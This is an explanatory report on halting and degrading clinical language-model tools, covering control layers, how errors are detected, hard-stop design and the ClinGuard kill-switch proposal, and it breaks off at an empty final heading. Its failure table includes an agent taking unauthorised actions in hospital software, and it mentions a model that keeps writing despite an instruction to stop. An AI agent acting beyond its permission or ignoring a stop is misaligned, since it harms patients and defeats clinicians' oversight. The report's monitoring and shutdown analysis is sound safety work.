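# Emergency shutdown of language models in clinical care: hard stops, graceful degradation and keeping care running

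## Which language models do hospitals run, and who controls them?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and then generates text. A clinical language-model deployment is such a model, together with the software around it, used in the care or records of real patients. Hospitals use these systems to write visit notes, summarise charts, draft replies to patients and suggest orders, and have begun to let some of them carry out tasks in other software. Emergency shutdown means halting or cutting back a system that malfunctions, for instance by adding a drug the patient never took to the notes, and keeping patient care running while the system is off.

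Most of these tools appear inside the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main record system. Epic is the largest EHR vendor in the United States, with 43.7% of the acute-care market (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, 2026). It sells its language-model features as Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing. Microsoft (2023) announced that Epic was building note summaries and other features on its Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud. McGunigal (2025), in *Healthcare Intelligence*, counted 374 Epic customers using generative AI by May 2025.

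### What the systems do

The uses differ in how directly the model's output reaches the patient. Patients are most likely to notice the ambient scribe, a tool that listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note. Older dictation software needed rigid commands. KCUR's *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals* (2026) describes newer apps that run in the background, filter out small talk and sort the clinical details into a structured note. Nurses have started to use the same technology, although they do much of their work in silence. Nurses at Mount Sinai Medical Center in Miami Beach had to learn to speak their findings aloud into a handheld device while examining the patient, according to TechTarget's *After success with physicians, Mount Sinai Medical Center expands ambient AI*.

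Other tools read the chart instead of the conversation. Art's summary feature, which condenses a chart before a visit, was running more than 16 million times a month in February 2026, by Epic's count. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which Stanford Medicine built for itself. Clinicians can use a chat window inside the EHR to ask, for example, whether a patient has had recent chemotherapy. Stanford also runs seven automations on the same platform. These are fixed combinations of prompt and data that process many charts without anyone typing a question. One screens for infections after surgery, and another for patients who may be suitable for hospice care.

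At Memorial Hermann, a Houston health system, Art drafts plain-language notes to patients about their test results, and clinicians edit them before sending. Memorial Hermann (2026) reported that patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about results when the clinician had started from a draft. Order suggestions arrived in February 2026 with Epic's own scribe, which queues orders based on the conversation in the room. In TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026), an Epic vice president called the current product "more of a passive scribe" and said the company wanted an "active assistant".

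An agent is a language-model system that takes actions through other software. In TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, Epic's chief medical officer described an agent that reads a chest X-ray report, enters the incidental finding in the patient's record and schedules the follow-up appointment. Hospitals can also build their own agents in Epic's Agent Factory, which early adopters use now and Epic plans to offer widely in 2027. Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, reported in October that Epic's agents could now perform tasks in other companies' applications. Actions taken in those applications are recorded outside the EHR, and switching off the agent does not undo them.

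In patient-facing chat, answers go straight to the patient's screen. In March 2026, Sutter Health became the first to turn on Ask Emmie, which answers health questions using the patient's own record. Emmie can also transfer patients to a live chat with staff, but only if someone is available to respond.

### How many hospitals use them

The most careful count of ambient scribes is *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), by two researchers at Emory University. Of the 6,561 US hospitals they took from Medicare's enrolment files, they classed 2,784 (42.4%) as Epic users. With Epic's permission, they checked which of these belonged to a health system that had installed, or was installing, at least one of the 12 scribes in Epic's marketplace for outside products. In June 2025, 1,744 did, or 62.6% of the Epic users. Three products, DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor,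 made up more than 80% of the installations, so a fault at one vendor could affect many hospitals at once.

The method counts a hospital as an adopter if its parent system has adopted the tool, even if only some sites have it. It leaves out hospitals on other record systems, although other vendors sell similar products, as TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses* shows. It also predates the release of Epic's own scribe. Seven organisations had that scribe in February 2026, and a later report, relayed in MarketScale's *Epic is turning its EHR into an AI command center*, put the number above 60. By August, according to Fierce Healthcare, the version for bedside nurses was live at 11 health systems and Art's summaries at more than 300. Epic said in March that over 85% of its customers used its AI in some form. These are a vendor's figures and they count organisations,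 so a system with one pilot clinic can count as much as one with thousands of users.

Hospitals have also begun to buy directly from the model makers. Baylor Scott & White and Boston Children's use OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare, and Banner Health was an early adopter of Anthropic's rival product, according to *AdventHealth deploys ChatGPT for Healthcare* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### One request and its layers

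A single note can depend on software from more than one company. Epic's chief executive described the design of its scribe in an account published by Darwin Research. The clinician records the visit with one of Epic's mobile apps, Microsoft's Dragon software transcribes the recording and marks who said what, and components from both companies assemble the note. The draft then appears in the EHR for the clinician to correct.

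A gateway may sit between the application and the model. It is software that receives each request, checks it and routes it to a model. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes one in a large enterprise that is not a hospital. Every developer there writes to a single interface under a single identity, and the gateway applies the company's rules to each request, which adds a median delay of a few milliseconds. Hospitals use gateways too. *EHR-MCP* (2025) describes a test of chart retrieval at a working hospital, which added a shared gateway because so many departments wanted language-model applications. The EHR copies its data to a warehouse each day, a retrieval program fetches the data relevant to the question, and the request goes over an encrypted connection to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud.

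Each layer has its own owner and its own reach. The table gives the usual arrangement; contracts vary.

| Layer | Who can switch it off | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone or EHR screen | The clinician for one visit; the hospital's EHR team for everyone | One use, or one feature |
| Vendor application | The hospital's administrators for their own site; the vendor for all customers | That product |
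| Gateway | Whoever runs it: hospital IT or the vendor | Every tool that sends requests through it |
| Model provider | The company that supplies the model | Every application that relies on the model and has no substitute |
| Cloud host | The cloud company; the hospital, for its own subscription | Everything that runs there |

Several parties must help set up the connection between ChatGPT and Epic, which OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced in September. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, OpenAI approves the hospital's request for the app, the hospital's Epic team enables it, a workspace administrator publishes the plugin and chooses who may use it, and each clinician signs in with a personal Epic account. The hospital can disconnect the two systems from either Epic or its ChatGPT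 workspace. Because the connection is read-only and cannot place orders or message patients, disconnecting it leaves no half-finished action in the chart.

Hospitals have less control over the model itself, which can change while the interface stays the same. *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (Snider, 2026) describes a message-drafting tool that moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 during testing in August 2024, then through GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and reached GPT-5.1 in April 2026. A hospital can return to last year's version only if the provider still offers it.

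### Hospitals that run their own

Stanford built ChatEHR partly to reduce its dependence on vendors. The hospital owns the application and the routing software, which picks a model according to the length of the record. The hospital logs errors and timeouts, and it reruns each automation's test set whenever a provider updates or retires a model, so that staff can choose a replacement. In the months after the September 2025 launch, 1,075 users completed the training and held more than 23,000 sessions. Shah and colleagues report that the models for the chat window cost about $1,500 a month, paid per request, so an outside supplier can still cut off a model, although Stanford can route requests to another. Stanford has more control over the cloud layer than a hospital that buys a scribe product. *Development of secure infrastructure for advancing generative artificial intelligence research in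 healthcare* describes a dedicated Azure subscription in which Stanford's own infrastructure team deploys the models.

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels runs an openly available model, Qwen3-235B, on its own server. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the hospital's assistant, which opens inside Epic and which 1,028 people used over five months. The gateway is also on site, and no patient data leave the hospital network. The hospital can stop every layer of the model's operation itself, and no model company can withdraw the model. But the hospital also has to repair whatever breaks. The server cost $400,000, though Griot and colleagues estimate that hardware for smaller models costs under $50,000.

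Customers can still intervene in the tools they buy. WashU IT (2026) reported that staff at Washington University in St. Louis had already tested, paused and reworked some Epic tools because they offered poor value or users were dissatisfied. Such problems leave more time for deliberation than a safety fault does. A hospital that can switch off a tool also needs to decide who may do so. Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a US non-profit patient-safety organisation, asked "Who has the authority?" in a talk on AI medical devices. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides his question into three decisions that a hospital should assign beforehand: the immediate override, the suspension of a tool across a unit, and the judgement that it is safe to restart. Laws on this authority differ by country and by type of tool.

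### Stopping, cutting back and carrying on

A hard stop is a control that immediately ends all output and action by a system or one of its functions. Graceful degradation is a planned move to a reduced but still useful level of service, called a degraded mode. If an AI scribe starts garbling medication lists, a hard stop shuts it off in every exam room. A degraded mode might keep the transcript but stop drafting notes, or keep drafting notes but hold each one out of the record until someone has checked it.

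A fallback is whatever does the work when the normal system does not, whether an older version, another model, fixed rules or people. For the scribe, it is usually a clinician typing the note. Workflow preservation means keeping the clinical task going, with or without the model, so that the visit still ends with a usable note. A stopped system is in a safe state when it adds no further danger to patients. Errors already in the charts remain there, and finding them is a separate task.

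Whether it is safe to switch a machine off depends on what the machine does. Stopping a bench saw removes the danger from its moving blade. A ventilator breathes for the patient, so stopping it creates an emergency unless another means of ventilation is ready. Applying this distinction to language models is design reasoning based on what each tool does on a ward, not on measurements of harm.

Tools that draft messages or summarize charts can be stopped abruptly without harm, because clinicians can still write replies and read charts themselves, though this takes longer. A scribe can be stopped safely between visits, but during a visit it may hold the only record of what the patient has said so far. Order suggestions are safe to lose if the clinician knows they are off, but a clinician who expects the queue to fill by itself may overlook an order that never appeared. Stanford's infection screen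 poses the same risk, because if it stops without notice, clinicians can't tell whether an unflagged patient is healthy or was never screened.

Agents and patient chatbots are among the riskier systems to stop suddenly. An agent stopped partway through a task may have cancelled one appointment without booking the next. A patient describing chest pain at night needs another way to get help if the chat shuts down.

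A tool can also move from one group to the other as the hospital gets used to it. One Stanford automation that identifies patients who could transfer to a less intensive site saves staff from reviewing about 120 charts a day, or roughly four hours of case managers' time. Ochsner Health, a Louisiana system, credits Emmie with saving its call-centre staff more than 1,000 hours over ten months. Just after a tool is installed, the people who used to do its work are still available to do it. If the hospital has since given them other duties, switching off the tool leaves nobody assigned to that work.

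### Two opposed dangers

A faulty system exposes patients to its errors while it stays on, but turning it off also puts them at risk because staff have handed work over to it. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* ranks similar dangers first and second for 2026. The first is misuse of AI chatbots, and the second is being unprepared for a "digital darkness" event, a sudden loss of access to electronic systems and patient information. ECRI illustrates the first hazard with a chatbot that approved placing an electrosurgical return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade, which would have put the patient at risk of burns.

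Neither entry exactly matches a hospital's own language-model tools. The first covers general products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which both patients and clinicians use. ECRI notes that these products are neither regulated as medical devices nor validated for health care. The second covers the loss of whole record systems, which is far more disruptive than losing one AI scribe. ECRI bases its ranking on incident investigations, reporting databases and its own device tests. The order reflects its experts' judgement of what deserves attention, not an estimate of how many patients each hazard harms.

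## How do these systems go wrong, and how soon would anyone notice?

The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more harm a system can do before anyone switches it off. If an ambient scribe returns an error message, the clinician sees the failure immediately, but if it drops the word "no" from a sentence, the note still looks normal and the clinician may sign it. The table compares eight failures by what staff would notice and what has to happen before they notice it. The entries are inferences from how the tools work, not counts of incidents.

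| Failure | What staff would notice | What the first response has to do |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | An error message or an empty draft | Give the task to people or another tool |
| Slow answers | A wait, which busy staff may tolerate for hours | Set a time limit after which a slow answer counts as none |
| Plausible false content | Nothing, unless someone checks the text against the visit or the chart | Stop new text and search for the notes already affected |
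| Omissions | Usually nothing, because the text still reads well | Make the same search against the recording or chart, since the note holds no trace of what is missing |
| Change after a silent vendor update | Perhaps a shift in style or length | Establish when the behaviour changed and return to the earlier version, if the provider still offers it |
| Faulty input data | Nothing, if the missing data make the patient look well | Repair the data feed; a replacement model would repeat the error |
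| Security breach | Often nothing in the output | Cut off the intruder's access and keep the logs; an older version may have the same weakness |
| Unauthorised action by an agent | A changed appointment or order, possibly in another company's software | Withdraw the agent's permission to act, then reverse what it did |

Some of these problems can cause others. An update can produce omissions, for example, and an intruder can corrupt the input. Staff usually notice the effect first and then have to trace the cause, so they often begin responding before anyone knows which row applies.

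*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) quantifies the difference between obvious and hidden failures in AI that reads medical images. It uses a method from radiation oncology that scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how often it happens, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three scores. A hardware failure scored 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, and improper input scored 2 × 5 × 3 = 30. A model that gives erratic results on ordinary input scored 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. The 10 means that staff would catch the failure at most one time in five. These scores are judgements rather than measurements. The detection score of 3 for improper input also suits images better than text, because a scan of the wrong type tends to produce output that looks wrong, while a language model given a chart missing its last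 week of blood results still writes a fluent summary of everything else.

### How long hidden faults lasted in older systems

The best record of undetected faults comes from clinical decision support, the fixed rules in an electronic health record that prompt a clinician to order a test or avoid a drug. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One rule reminded clinicians to order a yearly thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can damage the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still checked for 40.

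Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, and the rule applied only after a year of treatment, so the fault had no effect for the first year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. A researcher found the problem in February 2013, more than three years after the change, when he tried to demonstrate the reminder and it failed to appear. The team fixed it the next day. Wright and colleagues estimate that 9,774 reminders never appeared.

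They then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and found another faulty one, a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead. It had been faulty for 850 days, and an estimated 176,708 alerts were missing, although one child can account for several. Someone had added conditions on sex and smoking status to the rule without filling in any values, and the software treated the empty conditions as false for every child. Most likely, an analyst had opened the wrong rule. The hospital did not routinely check that rules still worked when nobody had meant to change them.

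Users noticed much sooner when a fault produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade, the system generated 1.24 million alerts when about 381,000 would have been normal. One suggested mammography for a healthy two-month-old boy. Many users reported the problem immediately. Another alert began recommending aspirin-type drugs for patients who already took them, because an outside drug-classification service had failed after a server restart. Users complained almost at once, but the fault lasted 19 days while the teams looked for its cause.

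*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later collected 68 cases from 14 US sites. Users had reported 37 of them, and reviews of alert counts had uncovered 17. In 33 cases the rule fired when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. Because most of the cases came from staff who already knew about them, the collection probably understates how often alerts fail to fire. At one site, an outside service that advised on imaging orders returned nothing for four days, and nobody complained. An automated monitor detected the failure when the daily count fell from over 1,000 to zero. Three of the faults slowed the EHR instead, and an inefficient query behind a single blood-pressure alert could delay every other function. A slow language-model tool that shares resources with the EHR could have the same effect, even on staff who never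 use the tool.

These are rules rather than language models, whose failures can be harder or easier to notice. A broken scribe can be harder to notice because it still produces the usual number of notes, whereas a broken rule causes a drop in the daily alert count. It can be easier to notice because a clinician is supposed to read every note before signing it, whereas a missing alert leaves nothing to review.

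### What is wrong with the notes

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans, compared 11 ambient scribes with human note-writers. Ashok Reddy and colleagues published the results in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. They recorded five simulated primary-care visits with trained actors: acute back pain, chest pain, newly diagnosed diabetes, a pharmacy consultation and a nurse's heart failure follow-up. According to Federal Practitioner, two of the recordings had accented speech, one had background noise and one had a speaker in a medical mask. All 11 scribes and three clinicians wrote a note from each recording, and six raters scored the notes without knowing which ones humans had written.

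The raters used a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, which awards up to five points in each of ten domains, including accuracy, thoroughness and freedom from hallucination (content the model made up). The human notes scored higher in every case. Epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports scores out of 50 of 42.2 for the human notes and 34.8 for the AI notes for chest pain, and 38.4 and 32.8 for heart failure. In the back-pain visit, which had the background noise, the scores were 43.8 and 20.3. HealthDay (2026) reported that, across all the cases, the AI scribes lost the most points on thoroughness (1.23 out of five), followed by organisation and usefulness.

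Readers would probably distrust a note that scored 20 out of 50. They are more likely to accept notes that scored in the mid-thirties, which came from recordings without the noise. The study has three limits. Vendor contracts prevented the researchers from interpreting results for individual products, so the averages may hide one good scribe or one terrible one. The human writers worked outside a real clinic, with no patients waiting. The raters scored drafts before any clinician had corrected them.

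In ordinary practice, clinicians' notes may be worse than an ambient scribe's. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compares 18 pairs of notes from real outpatient appointments, in which the scribe averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians 34.6. The scribe's notes were more thorough (4.56 against 3.94 out of five) but slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83). Eighteen pairs are too few to settle much, and the accuracy gap could be chance. Still, a mistake is harder to catch in a full, well-organised note than in a thin one. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* reports a scribe average of 36.2 out of 50, with the lowest marks for thoroughness.

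Quality scores do not measure how many dangerous errors a note contains. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, led a 2025 study of five AI scribes that found an average of 3.0 errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm. She told Federal Practitioner that no current research examines notes after clinicians have edited them. Researchers therefore don't know how many of these errors remain in the edited version that enters the chart.

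Omissions seem to be the most common error. Maxim Topaz, who researches nursing and data science at Columbia University, told the same journal that they are harder to spot than fabrications because the text around them still makes sense. A scribe also cannot record what a clinician notices but does not say aloud, such as a swollen ankle. False content can be just as easy to miss. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, points out that "do" and "don't" sound alike. One of her patients said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe recorded her as a vegetarian.

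### Forty faulty notes a day

In a hypothetical health system, an ambient scribe writes 8,000 notes a day. One night the vendor updates the model without telling its customers. From the next morning, 0.5% of the notes, or 40 a day, lose a negation, so that "no chest pain", for example, becomes "chest pain".

The silent update is a realistic assumption. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes that hospitals may not always know when a vendor changes the model underneath a product. Several signals could reveal the change, but each would miss this fault for a different reason. The simplest signal, the daily count that exposed the broken imaging service, stays at 8,000.

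**Clinician edits.** If a model gets worse, clinicians should have more to correct. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes how one vendor measures this, dividing the number of words added, deleted or replaced by the length of the finished note. Putting "no" back into a 300-word note is one edit, or 0.3%. If clinicians corrected all 40 faulty notes this way, the average across 8,000 would rise by less than two thousandths of a percentage point, and if they missed all 40, it would not change. Edit rates can reveal a model that has become generally worse, but they count a missing "no" the same as any other word.

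Outside an audit, an unedited note is also ambiguous, because it may be a perfect draft or one that nobody read. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians who audited 494 of their own notes said that 21.1% needed no changes. The hospital may not even have the data. In the pilot that used the vendor's measure, the vendor could supply note-level figures for only 960 of 7,545 notes because of technical problems.

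**Complaints.** Users found more than half of the decision-support faults in the 14-site collection, but they were much more likely to report a false alert than a missing one. The scribe's fault is also hard to discover because its errors are spread across many clinicians. If each clinician writes 20 notes a day, the 8,000 notes belong to 400 people, and each of them meets a faulty note about once in ten working days. A clinician who spots one will probably correct it and take it for an ordinary slip. The pattern will be visible only if people report the 40 errors to one place.

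**Sampled review.** Suppose reviewers check 100 random notes each day against the recordings and never miss an error. Each note has a 99.5% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 100 are sound is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%. The reviewers therefore find at least one faulty note on 39% of days. On average they take 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.5 days, to find the first, and by then the scribe has written roughly 100 faulty notes. In about 8% of cases, they would find none in five days, while the scribe wrote 200.

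Real reviewers miss some errors. If they miss half, the average delay rises to 4.5 days and 180 faulty notes. The increase is the same if reviewers catch every error but dismiss the first lost negation as a stray mistake and wait for a second. To have a 95% chance of finding a faulty note on the first day, they would have to check about 600 notes. A reviewer who has only the finished note, without the recording or a transcript, cannot see the error, because "chest pain" is an ordinary thing to find in a note.

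A second language model can act as a grader and read every note, which a person cannot. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of such graders. Where researchers had compared them with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied widely between tasks. Graders can favour long or fluent answers and overlook weak reasoning. They may also prefer output from models related to them, and they can share the failings of the model they grade.

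Suppose a good grader catches 30 of the 40 faulty notes and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. Staff would have about 110 flagged notes to read each day, 80 of them false alarms. That is about as much reading as the random sample requires, but it would turn up 30 faults on the first day instead of one every two or three days. However, the grader depends on an accurate source. If the transcription software had transcribed "don't" as "do", the note would match the transcript and the grader would miss the error.

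The hospital can also keep a fixed set of recordings with known correct notes and run them through the scribe again. Stanford does something similar for its automations whenever a provider updates or retires a model. Because some updates are unannounced, the hospital has to run the tests on a schedule, perhaps every night. If the set contains 200 visits that resemble ordinary ones, and each has a 0.5% chance of triggering the fault, there is a 37% chance that none of them will. A smaller set built around negations could reveal the fault overnight, but only if someone had thought of negations beforehand. Tests with recorded visits also can't detect a broken data feed in the live system.

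The five signals work best together, because one often reveals problems that another misses. A hospital can't use them alone to decide how many faulty notes justify switching the scribe off, because that depends on what the clinic loses without it.

### Following a skill across several tools

Monitoring each language-model tool separately can miss a fault that several tools share. Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring, which groups tools by the skill they use. For example, the scribe, the hospital-course summary and the discharge instructions might all rely on summarising. Other skills include extracting information, translating and answering clinical questions.

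They argue for it because language models differ from older clinical algorithms. A sepsis predictor learns one task from one set of patients and loses accuracy as the patients change, so it makes sense to monitor its accuracy on that task. A general language model was never trained on the hospital's patients or for the particular task it performs there. Its performance varies with prompts, the age of its knowledge and the way staff use it, and the same weakness can appear in several tools at once.

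Kellogg and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined hospital where all three summarising tools occasionally leave out information. There are too few reports about each tool to suggest a pattern, but the combined reports show that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. Adding one step that shortens the input fixes all three tools.

An example with invented numbers shows why pooling reports helps. Suppose each of three tools normally gets two reports of omissions a week, and one week each gets four. Chance alone would give a single tool four or more reports about one week in seven, so its owner would have little reason to act. The three tools together would have 12 reports instead of the usual six, and chance would produce a total that high only about one week in 50. But pooling can also hide a fault. If only one tool has gone wrong, the total is eight, and chance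 would produce a total that high about one week in four. The hospital therefore needs to look at the reports both for each tool and for all the tools together.

Pooling makes most sense for tools that run on the same underlying model, and Kellogg and colleagues would organise the monitoring model by model. They add that a weakness in one model should prompt checks of related ones, because many models learn from similar text. A hospital that buys its scribe from one vendor and its chart summaries from another may first have to ask both vendors which model they use. Kellogg and colleagues also suggest tracking the response time of each query, since a sudden shift may indicate that the model's behaviour has changed. In the running example, such a shift would give the hospital a reason to run its test cases the morning after the update, before any reviewer had found a faulty note.

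The method is still a proposal. Kellogg and colleagues have not settled how often to measure each skill or how large a change should raise an alarm. Many of their measures still need human reviewers, so the team suggests that automated graders screen the output and people examine what the graders flag. The monitoring may never capture prompts that staff write for their own private use. For the riskiest uses, such as a model that recommends treatment with no clinician checking it, the team would still monitor each tool separately.

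## How does a hard stop work?

In the running example, reviewers have found two notes with lost negations by Wednesday morning, the third day after the silent update, and they want the scribe turned off. A hospital can usually stop a scribe at several points, from the setting that displays it in the EHR to the company that runs the model. The table compares six of these controls. The speeds are estimates based on how each control works, not measurements, and contracts may give a control to a different party than the table shows.

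| Where the stop acts | Who can act | Speed | What stops | What else goes dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHR feature setting | The hospital's EHR team | Minutes, or longer for users who are already logged in | The scribe's button, for everyone or for chosen clinics | Nothing, but a separate phone app may keep working |
| Flag in the vendor's application | The hospital's administrator or the vendor | Seconds to minutes, once each device has fetched the new setting | One function or the whole product | Any function that uses the same flag |
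| Gateway | Hospital IT, or the vendor if it runs the gateway | Seconds for new requests; one already running may finish | Every request from the scribe | Other tools, if the gateway can't tell them apart |
| Revoked credentials | Whoever holds the account with the model provider, often the scribe's vendor | Seconds to minutes | Every request that uses the key | All tools on the same key, including any grader that checks the notes |
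| Vendor's service | The vendor | Minutes to hours, because the hospital must first reach someone | The product at one hospital or at all of them | Possibly the stored recordings and transcripts |
| Model provider | The provider | Outside the hospital's control | Every application on that model or account | Unrelated products, and perhaps the older version needed for comparison |

A flag is a setting that a program checks while it runs, so changing the flag changes the program's behaviour without a new version. Credentials are the secret keys that one program uses to identify itself to another. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of four large model vendors and found that all of them let customers control access, for instance by project or individual key. A hospital with its own account can therefore give each tool a separate key and revoke only the scribe's. The provider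 can also restrict access without the hospital's agreement. Anthropic, for example, can slow, suspend or end a customer's access for breaches of its usage policy, according to its documentation.

Controls close to the clinician disrupt the fewest other tools, but they are the easiest to bypass by accident. If the hospital removes the scribe from the EHR screen, the vendor's phone app may keep sending drafts. A block at the gateway stops both, provided both send their requests through it. It therefore makes sense to switch off the feature where users can see that it has gone, then block it further back in case any requests still get through.

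### How far the machinery standards carry over

Factories had emergency stops long before hospitals had language models. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), international standard ISO 13850, requires a stop that one person can trigger with a single action. The stop must work at all times and override everything else the machine is doing. The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the emergency stop, and the reset must not restart the machine. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), IEC 60204-1, covers machines' electrical equipment, including the emergency stop.

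Engineers sort stops into three categories, according to Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once and lets moving parts come to rest on their own. The nearest software equivalent is a gateway block or a revoked key, which can interrupt work in progress. In the running example, the scribe writes 8,000 notes over a ten-hour day, or 800 an hour. If each recording lasts 15 minutes, clinicians are recording about 200 visits at any moment. An app that discards its recording when it loses the connection would lose part of each of those 200 recordings.

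A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows to a halt, then cuts it. This carries over best to the scribe. The app finishes and saves the current recordings, starts no new ones and drafts nothing. The hospital then withdraws the app's access to the model. The stop needs a deadline, because a malfunctioning program may never finish its closing steps. Agents need a more elaborate version because they can leave an action half done.

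Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. A paused scribe would stay connected but produce no text. A summary published with ISO's standard lists only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops and leaves the choice between them to a risk assessment. *How machines stop in emergency situations*, a trade-press article in Control Design, treats category 1 as the normal choice. Category 2 is also a poor fit for a software emergency because a routine settings update could turn a paused tool back on, so a pause is more useful for cutting a service back.

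ISO also warns that some auxiliary equipment may have to keep running during a stop, such as a magnetic chuck that holds a metal workpiece in place. For a scribe, the equivalent is the storage that holds recordings and logs. Shutting it down along with the model would destroy the evidence needed to repair the notes.

The comparison is weaker in two ways. First, ISO wants the stop designed so that nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing it. A hospital can do this for a scribe, but for a patient chatbot or an infection screen it must arrange a replacement first. Second, a false sentence written by a scribe can still mislead a clinician months after the scribe has stopped, whereas a saw cannot cut anyone once it stops moving.

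### What a clinical stop needs

Sittig and Singh (2025) apply the idea to hospitals in *Recommendations to ensure safety of AI in real-world clinical care*, a commentary in *JAMA*. According to the summary *Safety of AI in real world clinical care*, they recommend that authorised staff be able to disable an AI system at any time if it has an urgent malfunction, with policies for working without it like those for an EHR outage. The recommendation does not specify how to engineer this. The requirements below combine the machinery standard with reasoning about how language-model tools work, and no trial has tested them together.

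A hard stop should take one action. A nurse manager or IT worker on a night shift should not have to find three settings on three administration screens when a single control can change all three. Kollmorgen, a maker of motors and drives, says in *Stop and Emergency Stop function* that users must understand an emergency stop immediately, without consulting instructions. The control's label should therefore name what it stops, for example "AI scribe, all clinics". ISO likewise requires the area that each stop device covers to be identifiable.

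The stop should use a flag or gateway rule that already exists, rather than require a new software release. Developers need time to build and test a release, and an app update reaches only the phones that install it. A later release also must not turn the scribe back on, just as resetting a machine's stop button must not restart the machine.

A hard stop uses a control outside the model, so it works whatever text the model generates. Adding "do not write any more notes" to the model's instructions is less reliable, because a faulty model might keep writing notes despite the instruction. Staff can confirm that the stop has worked by counting new drafts, which should fall to zero.

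When a hard stop switches off the scribe, clinicians need a clear notice. If they see only an error, they may keep retrying or assume their own device is broken. The notice should state that the hospital has switched the scribe off and when, how to document the visit, and which existing notes need checking. Tools that normally run in the background need a notice as well.

A hard stop should have a log that records who used it, when and why, which model and prompt were running, and when the last draft arrived. The last draft can arrive several minutes after someone pressed the switch.

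A hospital can test the hard stop regularly by switching off the AI scribe in one clinic at a quiet hour and checking that drafts stop, other tools keep working, and the scribe stays off until someone approves a restart. A test in a separate training system would miss some faults, such as a phone app that bypasses the gateway.

### ClinGuard, a proposed design

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between a language model and the hospital's systems and includes a stop of this kind. The team, mostly at Duke University, designed it for coordination tasks such as finding a nursing-facility place for a patient who is ready to leave hospital. The model drafts a proposal, such as sending a referral packet to a particular facility. A separate program called the sentinel checks the proposal against the hospital's written rules and a fixed snapshot of the patient's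 data, then approves it, returns it for revision, blocks it or passes it to a person.

The model has no permission to carry out actions itself. An approved action goes through a connector that has only the permissions the action requires. A kill switch can shut down one pathway, such as nursing-facility placement, while the others continue. A separate circuit breaker automatically reduces the system's autonomy when monitoring data worsen.

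ClinGuard is a proof of concept, and no hospital has used it in live care. Wu and colleagues ran it on old and synthetic patient records, on one workstation connected to a hosted model. The kill switch took 0.131 milliseconds to act, while a typical complete request took 24 to 28 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model.

For a scribe, that speed hardly matters. In the running example, the scribe writes four faulty notes an hour, so a stop that takes five minutes lets through only about a third of a faulty note more than an instant stop would. The scribe wrote far more faulty notes in the two days before anyone pressed the switch. Speed would matter more for an agent that could send hundreds of messages in those five minutes.

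The bench tests also leave out the hardest part, which is halting an approved action on its way into a hospital's record system. Wu and colleagues have specified the connector that would write to a commercial EHR but have not built it. None of the 674 proposals in their main load test reached approval, partly because the test records lacked required forms. The team plans a trial at Duke Health in which a safety board would oversee preset triggers for the switch. Three of the five researchers, including Wu and Nagori, are inventors on a pending patent application for the system.

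ClinGuard fails closed, which means that if the sentinel can't confirm the current rules or write to its log, it authorises nothing. This keeps unchecked actions out of the chart, but a fault in the sentinel then stops every pathway, including those where the model is working properly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals would need contingency plans for this. The designer of a scribe app with a simpler flag must also decide in advance whether the app carries on or stops when it can't reach the server that holds the flag.

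### What stays behind

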